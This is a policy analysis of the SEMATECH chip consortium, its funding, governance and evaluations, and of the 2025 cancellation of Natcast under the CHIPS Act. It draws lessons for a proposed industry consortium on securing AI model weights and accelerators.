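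American chipmakers were used to working alone and wanted the government only as a customer. But most of them lost money in 1986, and Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor persuaded the others to consider acting together. Their trade association asked Washington for help, arguing that both the economy and national defense were at stake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already called the growing dependence on foreign chips for advanced weapons unacceptable. In December 1987, Congress authorized the Defense Department to help pay for SEMATECH, with a planned contribution of $100 million a year for five years.

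### Money, staff and control

Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) points out that this was hardest on small companies. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent of its revenue, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 percent. Members could leave on two years' notice. The state of Texas, its university and the city of Austin added incentives worth $68 million to bring the consortium to Austin.

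Members also had to send people, and about 220 of the 400 technical staff were engineers on loan from the companies. They stayed for 6 to 30 months and then took what they had learned home. William Spencer, who led SEMATECH in the 1990s, considered attracting the best people the most important condition for success. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, Spencer recalls that companies had to promote or reward engineers when they returned, or rivals would hire them away. Some engineers arrived with pet projects from their companies that had little to do with the common plan. SEMATECH also set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to control the contracts.

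The companies ran the consortium. Their representatives filled most of the board, and an advisory board of their technical executives set research priorities. A second body, SEMI/SEMATECH, represented the American companies that supplied equipment and materials, and had one seat on the main board. Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research program. The government money came as grants. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says this let the consortium change direction without renegotiating a contract.

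DARPA, which supervised the project for the Defense Department, had a board seat without a vote, but it had influence because it controlled the money. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that DARPA doubted the first research plan. Before it released funds in May 1988, DARPA made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed operating plan and to put at least 20 percent of its spending into research outside the consortium. GAO also checked SEMATECH's finances and technical progress almost every year.

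Members got first use of the results. They could use SEMATECH's patents freely, even in foreign plants that were at least 51 percent American-owned. The Defense Department could use the technology as a member would and pass it to contractors for defense work. Other American companies had to wait two years and then pay a small royalty. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year.

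The one-year rule soon caused trouble because equipment makers needed to sell worldwide, and Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH changed the rule so that suppliers could sell to anyone once a machine was ready, as long as members could order and receive it first. According to Irwin and Klenow, this head start was six to nine months. SEMATECH also dropped the two-year wait for its other technology.

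To prevent leaks, the consortium also limited proprietary information to staff who needed it, encrypted its online data and made outside advisers sign nondisclosure agreements. A poster in the Austin headquarters read "Loose Lips Sink Chips." These measures protected a commercial lead that would last a year or two at most, and SEMATECH expected its technology to reach foreign competitors eventually.

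### What the rivals would not share

The original plan was to build a factory and develop a complete manufacturing process together. SEMATECH meant to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally. It planned three stages, making circuit lines 0.8, 0.5 and then 0.35 microns (millionths of a meter) wide. Thinner lines allow more circuits on each chip. SEMATECH aimed to reach the last stage by 1993, six to twelve months before its leading foreign competitors.

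IBM and AT&T each contributed a working process for making memory chips, and SEMATECH finished its factory in less than half the usual time. The processes used 0.8-micron technology already in use at leading American companies, so sharing them was less generous than it looks. Rivals wanted to know about IBM and AT&T's next processes.

Moore recalled that members disagreed about what they were paying for. Some expected next-generation technology, while others expected joint research on how to run a factory. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines and made little progress, partly because it is hard to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. The consortium was not allowed to sell chips, so it had no reason to make them at that volume.

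In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then gave priority to these suppliers and paid them to improve existing machines and develop new ones. It reduced its work on manufacturing processes and dropped the testing and packaging of finished chips. By 1991, about 48 percent of its budget went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers, and its factory was running at about 60 percent of capacity.

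GAO attributes this change to the decline of the suppliers, which SEMATECH should have studied before it made its first plan. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) describes a move from "horizontal" research among competitors to "vertical" research between customers and suppliers. It gives a different main reason, that members did not want to share the manufacturing methods on which their sales depended. Spencer remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Both explanations are probably right. The suppliers' weakness explains where the money went, and the members' reluctance explains why they gave up the first plan so easily.

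Members did become more open over time. By the early 1990s, their engineers met about 200 times a year to discuss common manufacturing problems, and many companies found that they had been guarding much the same secrets. SEMATECH also ran "blind" comparisons, in which members submitted about 50 performance figures anonymously. Each could see its own rank but not which company the other figures came from. One company learned that it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the data to get a lower rate.

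The suppliers then had the same worry about leaks, since they were letting in engineers from several customers and could lose designs to competing suppliers. SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites, and suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. Members benefited from better equipment, so they did not need to own the designs.

Competitors in SEMATECH shared information about machines they all bought, such as how to test them, how often they broke down and what they cost to run. They were much less willing to share how they used those machines to make a better product. Similarly, AI companies could probably agree on the attacks a secure accelerator must resist, or publish a common test for it, much more easily than they could share their training software.

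### What the evaluations found

American companies recovered after SEMATECH began. CSIS reports that the US share of the world chip market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent by 1994, while Japan's fell from 46 percent to 36 percent. American equipment makers caught up with their Japanese competitors in 1992. But many other things changed in those years, and several studies have tried to estimate how much of the recovery SEMATECH caused.

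GAO reviewed SEMATECH's first five years and found that, by mid-1992, it was on schedule to show by the end of that year that it could make state-of-the-art chips with American equipment alone. Its stated mission had been world leadership in manufacturing, but GAO expected only parity in equipment. The Japanese would still make chips more cheaply because more of their chips worked. GAO also interviewed executives at 26 supplier companies, and 23 said that relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. Fourteen of 19 engineers who had returned to their companies called their time in Austin valuable or very valuable.

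These interviews are good evidence that participants thought the consortium was useful, and GAO was also willing to criticize it. But many of those it interviewed could hope for contracts. GAO also did not compare the suppliers with similar companies that had no connection to SEMATECH, so its review cannot show how the industry would have done without the consortium.

Irwin and Klenow compared the share of sales that SEMATECH members and nonmembers spent on research, using annual accounts from 71 American companies for 1970 to 1993. They allowed for lasting differences between companies, changes that affected everyone in a given year, and the age of each company. They wanted to distinguish between two hypotheses. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH makes companies pay for research they would otherwise underfund because rivals could easily copy it, so total spending rises. Under the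 "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so spending falls.

Suppose that each dollar spent at SEMATECH replaces θ dollars of each member's own research, and that the government matches the members' dues. If 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 percent of sales, the consortium's budget equals 28 percent of one company's sales and replaces research worth 28θ percent of sales at each company. Each company's total research spending, including its dues, therefore falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales. If θ were 0.09, for example, total spending would fall by about 1.5 percent of sales, and each dollar spent at SEMATECH would replace 9 cents of research at each company, or about $1.26 across all 14.

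Irwin and Klenow found that members cut their total research spending, including their dues, by about $300 million a year. They concluded that SEMATECH worked mainly by sharing research, and that this result did not justify a subsidy because companies have an incentive to save money together without one.

The study has serious weaknesses. Its sample included only 6 of the 14 members, and those were not a random selection. Using some of the same data, Flamm and Wang found that the study had swapped its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They could not reproduce most of the reported margins of error. One estimate, reported as a fall of 1.04 percent of sales, came out at almost zero. Another, which gave larger companies more weight, held up at about 1.5 percent. At least 12 of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors.

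Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The results became even less certain and changed with the choice of companies and years. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, if the data show anything at all.

They also questioned the argument against a subsidy. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on their own products. If they split the cost of that work, products that were too expensive may become worth developing, and total research may rise. Even if spending falls, the companies may be getting the same knowledge for less money. A cut in research spending therefore doesn't show that the government wasted its share, or that the share was necessary.

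*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. The companies had never consistently tracked the value of what they received, so the calculation relied on survey estimates from their own staff. The study counted a benefit as zero when a company would not estimate it, which probably made the return too low. However, staff who had worked with SEMATECH may have overestimated the benefits. The study did not estimate the return to the country as a whole, which matters most for public funding.

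John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral thesis studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. As Flamm and Wang summarize it, shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Some nonmembers also seemed to benefit. This is useful evidence that the benefits spread, but it measures what investors expected at the time.

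Grindley, Mowery and Silverman's 1994 article on SEMATECH is a study of how to design such a consortium. Flamm and Wang recommend it as a history but do not count it among the three studies that measured SEMATECH's effects with any rigor. Design studies like this one can explain why the research program changed, and they are the most useful kind for someone drafting the rules of a new body, but they cannot show how much of the industry's recovery SEMATECH caused.

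Trade policy is the main rival explanation for the recovery. A 1986 agreement with Japan stopped Japanese companies from selling chips below cost in the United States and other countries, and required Japan to open its market. The Reagan administration enforced it with sanctions. CSIS compares joint research, trade policy and the companies' own investment to the legs of a three-legged stool, and says it is pointless to ask which mattered most. But anyone deciding whether to pay for another SEMATECH needs to ask that question. Spencer also mentioned exchange rates and new technologies as factors.

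The strongest evidence in SEMATECH's favor is that most members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before, so they must have thought it was worth the money. It is harder to know whether they would have started without the government. When a DARPA official asked about this at the symposium, Clark McFadden of the law firm Dewey Ballantine thought it unlikely, because federal involvement made most of the companies feel they could not risk being left out.

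### Who complained, and who left

Smaller chipmakers were the main critics. GAO interviewed executives at ten American manufacturers that had not joined, and most said they could not afford the minimum dues of $1 million. Nearly all saw little or no benefit from the research, although half thought SEMATECH was helping the industry as a whole. Executives at companies such as Cypress Semiconductor also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. A small company that did join would have had little say over the research program.

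GAO suggested an associate membership that would open part of the work to small companies, but recognized that nobody would pay full dues if outsiders got nearly everything that members get. Moore counted SEMATECH's membership among its disappointments, because almost no new American companies joined even though the industry was growing fast.

Some members were unhappy too. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had moved from developing advanced processes to handing out money to equipment companies. SEMATECH made its largest such investment, $75 million, in GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, but the company still closed.

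On this record, capture seems to have been a moderate problem. Large companies chose the agenda, the dues favored them, and outsiders got the results late. But much of the money went to suppliers rather than to developing the members' own products, and the suppliers could soon sell the improved machines to the members' competitors. SEMATECH was also open enough about its objectives for GAO to see that it had missed its original mission.

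### After the federal money

Congress renewed the grants when the first five years ended, although GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending them. DARPA wanted to stop the special funding and pay for individual projects, partly to support longer-term research. In 1994, the companies announced that they would give up the money, and the subsidy ended in fiscal year 1996. Moore remembered that the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own," and put the federal total at about $850 million.

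SEMATECH had admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away Japanese chipmakers with operations in the United States. By the mid-1990s its members wanted to move from 200-millimeter to 300-millimeter wafers, but the new tools would cost more than $10 billion to develop, too much for one country's industry. In late 1995, SEMATECH set up a separate program with 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, each paying about $2 million for the first 18 months.

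The program tested suppliers' tools and worked on standards, but did not pay for new machines. Engineers on loan from the members filled about 90 percent of the technical jobs. In the previous change of wafer size, suppliers had produced ten incompatible systems for carrying wafers around a factory. This time the members and a parallel Japanese consortium agreed to accept only two. The work cost little by SEMATECH's standards and used no government money. In 1999, SEMATECH reorganized as International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members.

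SEMATECH shrank over the following years, and a research center in Albany, New York, eventually absorbed it. CSIS attributes the decline to the loss of public funding, and contrasts SEMATECH with IMEC, a Belgian research center that still gets about a quarter of its budget from government after 40 years. CSIS had a reason to stress this point, because it was arguing for steady funding of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which was modeled partly on SEMATECH. SEMATECH had also finished its original job. A research body that closes when its members no longer need it has not necessarily failed, but it would be a poor choice for work that has to continue as long as the threat does.

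### A "SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law program at the University of Texas School of Law, calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" in The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*. He wants AI companies to pay jointly for basic research that the market neglects, such as new kinds of AI beyond large language models and better tests of what models can do. The consortium would have a narrow scope, share its results widely and close when its work was done. The government would help companies cooperate without choosing winners.

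Some of the evidence in this short proposal is weaker than it looks. Frazier writes that Intel spent a total of $17 million on SEMATECH and saved $300 million. Irwin and Klenow cite a report that Intel spent $17 million per year and saved $200 million to $300 million. Over four or five years, that is a return of roughly three to one, whereas Frazier's figures imply almost eighteen to one.

Frazier does not propose security research, and new kinds of AI may be a poor subject for a consortium. The companies that lead in AI compete on exactly this, as chipmakers competed on their manufacturing processes. Security is closer to the equipment that SEMATECH's members all had to buy. Mayer warned in 1989 that other industries should copy the model with care, since its early progress depended on conditions that they might lack. Some of those conditions are different for AI security:

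| | Chipmakers in 1987 | AI companies today |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Japanese competitors were taking their customers | Foreign intelligence services may steal their models |
| Gain for members | More working chips and lower costs | Safer models, with much of the benefit going to the public |
| Number of companies | 14, with about 80 percent of American capacity | About half a dozen leading developers, plus cloud and chip companies |
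| Main suppliers | Hundreds of mostly small equipment makers | A few very large chip companies |
| Secrecy | Commercial secrets that lost value within a few years | Commercial secrets, model weights and classified information about attacks |

The shared threat is a weaker motive for AI companies than it was for chipmakers. In 1987, every chipmaker's chief executive could see the damage in the company's accounts, and GAO thought the personal involvement of senior executives was essential to SEMATECH's success. A stolen model may not affect its owner's quarterly results, and the owner may not even know about the theft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, as things stand, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. That warning does not move a board of directors as much as losing a third of its customers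 would, though a public theft might.

The case for subsidizing an AI consortium is stronger than it was for SEMATECH because the most expensive protections mainly benefit people outside the companies. Irwin and Klenow's commitment hypothesis describes this situation, in which matched funding and fixed dues serve a purpose. Several AI companies need much the same protection for their weights and could save money by sharing the work, but Irwin and Klenow would see no need to subsidize that. The consortium would also need a rule against early exits, since a member could leave as soon as it had the part it wanted.

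A consortium of only a few companies can agree on a plan more easily, and six of the likely members already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Just Security. Suppliers would be harder to influence. SEMATECH could influence small equipment makers because it offered them money, technical help and the prospect of sales to most of the American chip industry. Nvidia does not need research grants from its customers, but they could offer it a clear specification for a tamper-resistant accelerator and credible orders for it. Lawyers would look harder at a joint promise to buy than at joint research, though. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so they would be both customers and competitors of Nvidia within the consortium.

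SEMATECH's way of sharing knowledge would work for only part of the research. Engineers on loan to SEMATECH took what they learned in Austin back to their companies, and suppliers sold the improved machines around the world. Engineers on loan to an AI security consortium could take back test methods, specifications and reliability data, but not classified information about how a state attacks hardware. Once a protected accelerator was on sale, a foreign laboratory could also buy one and take it apart, so the design would have to remain secure against an attacker who had studied it for years.

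In 1989 SEMATECH signed a $110 million agreement with Sandia National Laboratories, whose staff helped small toolmakers make their equipment more reliable. An AI consortium would need a laboratory like Sandia to attack its prototypes as well as help improve them. SEMATECH's members could judge for themselves whether a machine broke down too often, but an AI consortium's members could not judge whether an accelerator would withstand a top intelligence service.

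A consortium of SEMATECH's size could pay for specifications, testing and prototype parts, but not for the secure data centers that Nevo proposes. SEMATECH's total federal funding would cover only a small part of one such site. An AI consortium would also have to start faster than SEMATECH, which spent most of its first two years on a plan it then abandoned. After a similar delay, a consortium founded in 2027 would begin useful work in 2029, when the SL5 Task Force hopes to have finished. It could save time by surveying suppliers first, as GAO recommended, and by leaving members' own training methods out of the program from the start.

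Smaller AI developers would probably complain as Cypress did. ProMarket has already published this objection to Project Glasswing. A consortium could answer it by setting dues at a fixed share of revenue, with no minimum or maximum, and letting nonmembers buy the finished hardware on the same day as members. These terms would remove some of the reason to join, so the government might have to pay more than half.

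The founders would also need to decide when federal funding should end. GAO suggested that funding for SEMATECH could depend on whether American companies had caught up with their Japanese competitors. For AI security, the government could stop paying for development once its own attack team had failed to extract the weights from a product that any American AI company could buy. It would still need to fund the team, because attackers will keep improving after the consortium closes.

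## The CHIPS Act research bodies and the cancellation of Natcast in 2025

The CHIPS Act of 2022 was the most ambitious American attempt at shared chip research since SEMATECH. Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build factories and $11 billion for research. Commerce promised most of the research money to Natcast, a new nonprofit. In August 2025, when Natcast had drawn down less than 1 percent of what it was promised, Commerce declared the agreement void. The dispute was over who had created Natcast and who could control it. Anyone who founds an AI security body with federal money will face the same questions.

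### What the law funded

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reviews how Commerce has used the money and covers four research programs. The largest was the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which was to do research, build prototypes, train workers and invest in startups. A packaging program would develop better ways to join several chips into one device, which matters more as circuits get harder to shrink. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, would improve metrology, the measurement science that chip factories rely on for quality. Congress also allowed up to three new institutes within Manufacturing USA, an existing network of public-private research partnerships, and required a committee of outside experts to advise on all four programs.

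Congress made security part of the center's job from the start, telling it to emphasize, among other things, "metrology for security and supply chain verification", which could include measuring a chip closely enough to tell whether someone has altered it. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a much larger security role for the center. Chips increasingly combine small pieces from different companies, so no single company can see every weakness in the finished product. IFP's example was a flaw in graphics chips from four vendors that let attackers spy on other users' conversations with language models. It proposed that the center help its members find and standardize fixes, and license any security inventions as widely and cheaply as possible. That would have covered some of the groundwork for a protected AI accelerator.

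### A nonprofit to run the center

Congress ordered the commerce secretary to establish the center as a consortium with private companies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, but did not say who would run it. In April 2023, NIST announced that Commerce expected a new, independent nonprofit to run it, because the operator would need neutrality and expertise. One of five former trustees and officials who spoke anonymously to Clare Zhang (2025) for *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* said that part of the idea was also to keep the center "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding."

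To keep the nonprofit independent, Commerce appointed a committee of five private citizens to choose its trustees. In October 2023 the trustees incorporated it in Delaware as SemiUS, a name they soon changed to Natcast.

According to a NIST fact sheet, the consortium was not a legal entity and had no staff. Natcast would employ the people and manage the buildings and equipment. Above it was a steering committee, whose powers are set out in the Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. Commerce had three votes, and the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had one each. A seventh vote would go to someone from the private sector approved by the commerce secretary. Natcast's chief executive had no vote. Before any new funding order above $25 million, Natcast had to write down the order's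 objectives, schedule and approximate cost and brief the committee.

Member companies held most of the seats on SEMATECH's board. At Natcast, companies would have had one vote in seven, so they would have struggled to steer the money toward their own products. Natcast did, however, have to consult them on its yearly strategic plan.

Natcast opened membership to companies and universities on September 30, 2024. Paying members could use the facilities, apply for research money and join shared projects and training. More than 50 organizations committed in the first month, and Natcast's *National Semiconductor Technology Center Surpasses 100-Member Milestone* (2025) put the number above 100 by February. Membership eventually reached 200. Some members had an extra reason to join, because certain factory subsidies, including one for the memory chip maker Micron, required the recipient to make reasonable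 efforts to take part. The total is good evidence of interest but weaker evidence that companies would have funded the center themselves.

Three facilities would fill the gap between small university experiments and research on a company's production line. In Albany, New York, the nonprofit NY Creates would receive up to $825 million for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. A plant at Arizona State University would let members make and test prototypes and new kinds of packaging. A center in California would host joint work on chip design. Natcast also planned the investment fund Congress had required, and chose seven nonprofits to share $11.5 million for training.

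The Albany site opened in July 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, almost three years after Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and the other two sites never opened.

### The January 2025 agreement

Published figures for Natcast's award differ because they cover different things. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce announced up to $6.3 billion for running the center. The packaging program had separately awarded Natcast $1.1 billion for the Arizona site, which brings the total to a maximum of $7.4 billion over ten years. An earlier figure of "over $5 billion" was only a statement of intent. The $11 billion that some writers cite for the center is the budget for all four research programs.

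Commerce signed the long-term agreement on January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office. It made Natcast the center's operator for ten years and required Commerce to make advance payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. It left out the usual "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end a contract because it no longer wants the work. Commerce could terminate the agreement only for certain reasons and by certain procedures.

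These terms are sensible for research that takes ten years, because a laboratory cannot hire specialists or order a lithography machine if its sponsor may soon withdraw its support. But coming four days before a change of government, they also looked like an attempt to commit the next administration to a project it had not chosen.

### The Justice Department's reasoning

Natcast's problems began well before the cancellation. Zhang's sources said that from the start of the new administration, Commerce Department leaders did not give Natcast the approvals it needed for its research agenda, new awards, investment fund and buildings.

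On August 20, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told Commerce orally that the creation of Natcast was illegal. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the agreement had been void from the beginning and that Commerce would not abide by it. NIST took over the center the same day.

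The Office of Legal Counsel set out the full argument on September 2 in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). Congress passed the control act in 1945 because agencies had been setting up corporations that spent federal money without congressional oversight. Under the act, an agency may not "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes it. The office had to decide whether such a law existed, whether Commerce had established Natcast, and whether Natcast acted as an agency.

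Commerce had relied for authorization on its duty to set up a public-private consortium and its general power to enter into contracts and other transactions, but the office found both too vague. Congress showed in the 2022 legislation that it knew how to authorize a corporation, because it explicitly directed the secretary of energy to create a nonprofit foundation. It gave the commerce secretary no such instruction.

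It was harder to decide whether Commerce had "established" Natcast, because private citizens had signed the founding documents. The office looked at the founders' ties to the agency, the support they received and the agency's influence on those documents. Commerce had picked the committee that chose the trustees. It had also given the trustees a 249-page guidebook, written partly by outside lawyers at Commerce's expense, with a draft certificate of incorporation, draft bylaws and more than a dozen ready-made policies. The trustees adopted much of it nearly word for word. One trustee, a former senior counselor to the commerce secretary, had helped write the plan for the center and choose the selection committee. The office concluded that an agency cannot avoid the law by getting private people to do what it may not do itself.

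In the office's view, Natcast also acted as an agency because its only function was to spend federal money on a task that Congress had given to Commerce. It had no private funding when the trustees incorporated it. The office contrasted Natcast with a company that it had cleared in 2000 to share earnings with NASA. Private investors had founded that company without NASA's help and written its bylaws themselves, and the company had its own commercial reason to make the deal work.

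Commerce had asked the office the same question before creating Natcast. The office informally advised that the plan was lawful, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk significant. That advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a foundation to be set up under a trade settlement with Canada. An American official would choose a group of private people, who would then choose the foundation's directors, and the office had thought this probably did not count as the government establishing the foundation. In 2025 the office dismissed that passage as a side remark and withdrew it.

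The 2025 reading is probably the better one on authorization, because it is hard to find specific permission for a corporation in a law that never mentions one. Its conclusion that Commerce established Natcast is more open to dispute, because Commerce had copied a procedure that the same office had tentatively accepted, and the office changed its mind only after a new administration asked again. The reversal has some independent support from GAO, which concluded in 1998 that an agency could not avoid the authorization requirement by directing another organization to act as incorporator, but the opinion is still internal executive branch advice.

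The office was less convincing about who would be hurt. It reasoned that only Natcast had relied on the earlier advice, since Natcast had drawn down just $50 million, and that Natcast's leaders had known the risk. But by then NY Creates had hired people, rented offices and bought equipment for the Albany facility. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but GAO found that $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

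### The charges about the trustees

Lutnick also made a political case in the letter. He objected that one member of the selection committee had worked in the Biden White House, that another was a partner in a venture capital firm whose portfolio companies had received federal grants, and that a third described herself as an advocate for social justice in technology. He wrote that most of Natcast's executives and many of its trustees had held positions at the Department of Commerce or on its advisory committee. The department's press release quoted him calling Natcast a "slush fund" that served only to "line the pockets of Biden loyalists."

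Many of these people also had long careers in the chip industry. Hanford spent more than 36 years at Synopsys, which makes chip design software, and the head of research had spent over 35 years at Intel. One trustee, Craig Barrett, had been Intel's chief executive. Manufacturing Dive also found that the chief financial officer had served under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. A national chip laboratory would be difficult to staff without hiring people who had recently advised the government on chips.

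The staffing charge and the legal defect are mostly separate. Natcast would have needed authorization from Congress whatever its trustees' politics, and a corporation that Congress had authorized by name could still have filled its board with friends of the administration. The two issues overlap only in the case of the former counselor who became a trustee, because personal ties to the agency help show that the agency was the real founder.

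Some people in both administrations thought Commerce had kept too little control over Natcast. A former trustee told Zhang that it had kept too much, since it could veto any of Natcast's programs. The Office of Legal Counsel found that Natcast had great autonomy in spending, although Commerce could reject certain projects and reviewed its yearly financial plans. These accounts may all be right, because Commerce could block projects but may not have been able to choose them.

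Commerce probably decided to end Natcast for political reasons, and the legal defect allowed it to do so. Commerce officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to match the current administration's priorities. The agreement had no clause allowing termination for convenience, so Commerce needed either a breach or a finding that no valid agreement had ever existed.

The cancellation of another research award supports this reading. In January 2025, Commerce awarded $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit much older than the CHIPS Act, to run a manufacturing institute. The institute worked on digital twins, virtual models of a production line that update as the real line runs, and had more than 100 members. Commerce raised no legal objection to the award but ended it for convenience in December 2025 because the work did not fit its priorities. The institute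 closed in February, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its staff.

### Equity stakes and a new charter

| Program | First arrangement | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology center | Natcast as operator, with up to $6.3 billion | Natcast closed; NIST runs the center itself |
| Packaging | $1.1 billion to Natcast and $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University | Natcast's award void; one of the others terminated and two on hold |
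| Metrology | 65 research projects inside NIST | One complete, 64 continuing |
| Manufacturing institute | $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation | Closed |

The three canceled awards, to Natcast, the institute and one packaging project, total $7.8 billion by GAO's count. Natcast laid off its employees and ceased operations in September 2025. According to one former official, almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the center left that year, most of them before the cancellation. Another former official thought NIST would need 200 to 300 people to carry out Natcast's plans. The advisory committee lapsed in November. GAO estimated the damage to the center as at least two years of planning, plus the closing costs.

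NIST's in-house metrology research was almost unaffected. It accounted for about two-thirds of the $507 million Commerce had spent from the $11 billion, and by May 2026 it had produced 91 publications and 25 published or proposed standards.

In September 2025, Commerce replaced the canceled programs with a single open call for proposals, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025). Until September 2029, companies, universities and federal laboratories can apply for $10 million or more, and NIST negotiates an other transaction agreement with each winner. As a condition of funding, NIST may ask for shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later), patent licenses or a share of revenue. NIST staff described this as a "venture capital-style approach" and strongly recommended that every applicant propose a financial return for the taxpayer. NIST's amended *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), issued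 in April, also allows investments in a company as a whole rather than in a particular research project.

The first deal was with xLight, a startup that wants to use a particle accelerator as the light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography. In December 2025 NIST signed a preliminary letter offering up to $150 million in return for $150 million of equity. *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder. xLight plans to begin using its prototype in 2028 at the Albany complex, where Natcast's facility had just opened.

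Larger deals followed in 2026. In May, Commerce announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies, half of it for a chip factory that IBM would spin off, according to Electronics360. In June, it awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials, and $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh conditions. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026) reports another $874 million, announced in July, for optical links, memory, packaging and other parts of advanced computers. Including xLight, these deals total about $3.8 billion for 19 companies, and Commerce expects to receive equity in all of them.

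The new approach is faster in one respect. NIST signed the xLight letter just over three months after it took over the center, while Natcast took almost a year after its incorporation to begin admitting members. But the new approach funds companies that each work on their own technology, and it gives competitors no place to work together on a shared problem. GAO also could not tell from Commerce's announcements how the awards fit the programs that Congress had required.

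The center still formally exists. NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026) puts the NIST office that awards the research money in charge of it. Its members are the companies that receive awards, several federal agencies and anyone else the office invites. The charter doesn't commit anyone to spend money, and a NIST official can change it at any time by notifying members. As of May 2026, Commerce had not yet talked to the Defense Department, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation about taking part. GAO recommended in August that Commerce write a detailed plan within a year, and Commerce agreed.

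GAO's review, published almost a year after the cancellation, mentions no lawsuit over Natcast. In March 2026, another nonprofit research consortium, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, sued several agencies, including Commerce, to stop them from taking away parts of its work, which includes running a national weather and climate research center. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court found that the balance of interests favored an injunction, citing the public's need for uninterrupted data. Natcast had no comparable service to protect, and because almost all its money came from Commerce, it had little to pay lawyers with once the payments stopped.

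### Imec's route to independence

Several of Natcast's founders had hoped to build an American version of imec, the Belgian research center that makes and tests advanced chip technology for companies from many countries. According to Zhang, imec began in 1984 with full government funding. By 2024, industry supplied 75 percent of its budget of about a billion dollars. A former Commerce official said that nearly every major chip company takes part, because imec is where the industry does its pre-competitive research.

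Funding from many customers makes a research body more independent than a contract with one agency does. No single company or minister could close imec by refusing to pay. This funding has also allowed imec to run long projects. IFP describes a 15-year effort to make gallium nitride transistors on ordinary silicon wafers, for which imec brought together equipment makers and chipmakers that would not have organized the work on their own. In December 2023 the resulting transistors outperformed industry alternatives.

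IFP wanted the American center to follow the same path in about a decade. Public money would pay for a central campus in the first five years, participation fees would grow in the next five, and contract research for individual companies would come last. Members would get free, nonexclusive licenses during the first ten years. IFP chose this order to avoid capture, since a young center that depends on a few large customers will end up doing their research. The plan's weakness is that the center would depend most on government in its early years, when it had produced the least, and Natcast lasted 22 months from its incorporation to the letter that ended it.

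An AI security body would find it harder to follow imec's path. Companies pay imec because they will use the results in products they sell. Confidential computing research also leads to such products, but SL5 research has few paying customers and would need public money for as long as the threat lasts. Imec also owes much of its commercial success to its openness to foreign companies, and a body that handles classified attack methods could not be as open.

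### Independence and control in a security body

Natcast's case shows that a contract with advance payments and no easy exit is weak protection when the sponsor's own lawyers can declare it void. A lawful contract would also have been vulnerable if it contained the usual clause letting the government terminate for convenience, as the digital twins institute found. The founders of a security body would still be tempted to repeat Natcast's design, because secure accelerators take years to develop and Nevo's proposed sprint could easily run from one administration into the next.

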